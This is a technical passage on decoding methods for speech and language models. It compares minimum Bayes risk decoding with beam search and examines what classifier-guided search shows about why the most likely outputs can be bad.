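*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) compared this method with beam search on recorded speech. The decoder used BLEU to choose among candidates sampled with very improbable tokens removed. Jinnai then scored the transcripts by word error rate, because scoring a method on the measure it optimises can overstate its gains. The table gives word error rates in percent for three sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on clean audiobook recordings.

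| Model | Beam 1 | Beam 5 | Beam 20 | Minimum Bayes risk, 4 samples | Minimum Bayes risk, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| medium | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| large-v3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Only the small model made more errors as the beam widened, which is the pattern we would expect from extremal failure. The medium model improved with a wider beam, and the large one hardly changed. Minimum Bayes risk decoding reduced errors in all three, so in the medium and large models it was probably correcting something other than damage from searching too hard. A proxy that correlates better with accuracy would explain the improvement, and using one is Garrabrant's remedy for regressional failure.

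Minimum Bayes risk decoding doesn't always beat beam search. On meeting recordings with added noise, the large model's error rate was 56.8% with minimum Bayes risk decoding and 38.0% with beam search. Jinnai also points out that the method chooses from the centre of the model's output. It can avoid an isolated bad mode but can't correct a bias in the model's ordinary output. If most samples are too short, the chosen one will be too short as well.

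Even when the new method avoids a bad mode, we can't be sure that the new proxy is the reason. An output with a probability of one in 12,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in 64 plain samples, so the empty translation would rarely be a candidate. The decoder also now chooses among complete texts instead of building one by maximisation. Changing the method therefore applies the remedies for regressional, extremal and causal failure all at once. Comparing the results with those from picking the most likely text in the same samples would isolate the effect of the proxy.

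Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give some reason to think that the choice of proxy matters. They drew 256 candidates per sentence from a translation model and used each of four similarity measures to choose among them. They split the score into four parts, such as how well a candidate matches a sample and how well the sample matches the candidate, and varied the weight of each. The effects of changing the weights depended mainly on the similarity measure and were broadly consistent across twelve combinations of language direction and test set. However, Sakai and colleagues evaluated the translations with the same four measures, so we can't tell from their results whether readers would notice the differences. A new proxy can also have its own blind spots, as when COMET accepted wrong dates and numbers.

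### Removing the bad outputs and searching again

Yoshida and colleagues' remedy keeps likelihood as the proxy. In attribute-conditional search, the decoder looks for the most probable output among those with a chosen attribute, such as a given length or a satisfactory answer. If every output either has the attribute or lacks it, conditioning excludes the outputs that lack it and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. For example, if we require captions to be non-empty, exact search returns "A cat", which ranked second to the empty caption.

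During a beam search, the decoder has to judge texts before they are finished. Yoshida and colleagues train a classifier that reads the beginning of an output and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, a. By Bayes' rule, the conditional probability of each new token y_t is

p(y_t | y_<t, a) = p(y_t | y_<t) × p(a | y_≤t) / p(a | y_<t)

where y_<t is the text before the token and y_≤t includes it. When the search adds the logarithms, each classifier term cancels with one from the next step, and only the latest remains. The score of a partial output is therefore its ordinary log-probability plus log p(a | y_≤t), apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Errors in the classifier's earlier estimates don't accumulate.

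In their fixed-length translation experiment, they compared this guided search with an ordinary beam search that blocked the end marker until the translation reached the required length. At the reference length and a beam width of 5, the guided search found the more likely translation for 62.5% of sentences and the ordinary search for 26.4%. The guided translations scored higher on BLEURT (63.9 against 59.9) and practically the same on BLEU.

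One of their selected examples shows why both can improve. The source is a remark that rain won't help the situation. With a limit of sixteen tokens, ordinary beam search ended with "It's raining that doesn't", at a log-probability of −19.35. It had kept a promising beginning that it couldn't finish within the limit. Guidance corrected this search error and produced "It does not help improve the situation", which is a better text and, at −10.24, about 9,000 times as likely.

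LLaMA-7B has too many kinds of bad mode to exclude by length alone. Yoshida and colleagues therefore generated answers to 14,000 instructions and scored them with a reward model. They labelled an answer satisfactory if it was non-empty and scored above a threshold, and 82.4% of the answers failed this test. They trained the classifier on these labels, then used it to guide a beam search of width 5 on 248 new instructions.

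| Judge | Preferred guided search | Tie | Preferred ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| the reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

The reward model unsurprisingly scored the guided answers higher, since the classifier was trained on its scores, but the human raters also clearly preferred those answers. Avoiding empty answers explains only part of the gain. When ordinary beam search returned some text, the guided answer still had a higher reward 59.9% of the time and a lower one 19% of the time.

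For LLaMA-7B, Yoshida and colleagues report these preferences but no comparison of likelihoods. The test therefore shows that a fairly simple search can get better answers out of a model with bad modes, but not that those answers were more likely than the ones they replaced. The finding that guided outputs were both more likely and better rests on the fixed-length experiments.

### How much can a successful remedy prove?

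A remedy that works is evidence for a diagnosis only if it should have failed under the rival diagnoses. The successful remedies are harder to interpret than the failure of exact search, which is evidence against a purely regressional explanation because independent noise can't make the highest-scoring option worse on average than a random sample.

The remedies are hard to interpret partly because regularising a proxy and finding a better one can be the same operation. Subtracting a penalty from likelihood gives a new score. When exact search maximises that score and returns good translations, we can say either that the penalty kept the search away from an extreme or that the new score includes a variable the old one lacked.

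Guided search has the same ambiguity. The classifier may help because it excludes unusual texts for which high likelihood doesn't indicate quality (the extremal reading), or because it supplies information about length or relevance that likelihood didn't contain (the missing-variable reading). Both readings predict an improvement. They differ only if the extremal claim is that very high likelihood is itself harmful, and the fixed-length translations already count against that. Even with a beam of 200, Yoshida and colleagues' guided search found translations with higher likelihood and higher BLEURT scores than ordinary search did, although their BLEU scores were slightly lower.

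How much we can learn from the success of guided search also depends on the attribute. If the attribute were "good", the most probable text with that attribute would be good by definition, whatever caused the original failure. Conditioning on length is much more informative, because we can count tokens without judging the text. The LLaMA-7B attribute is closer to "good", since a reward model trained to judge answers determined which ones passed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding a second proxy for quality, as it does when a decoder picks the best of several samples. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier did more than identify degenerate text and call the experiment suggestive.

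*Making the Most of your Model* uses narrower attributes for LLaMA-7B, with one classifier for whether an answer is complete and another for whether it is irrelevant. A stricter test would exclude only empty answers, copies of the prompt and repeated phrases, which a short program can detect, and then widen the beam. If the answers kept improving, a few recognisable kinds of text would account for the bad modes. If each exclusion only exposed another kind of bad text, the list of missing variables would keep growing, and a more accurate explanation would be that likelihood stops tracking quality among high-likelihood outputs.
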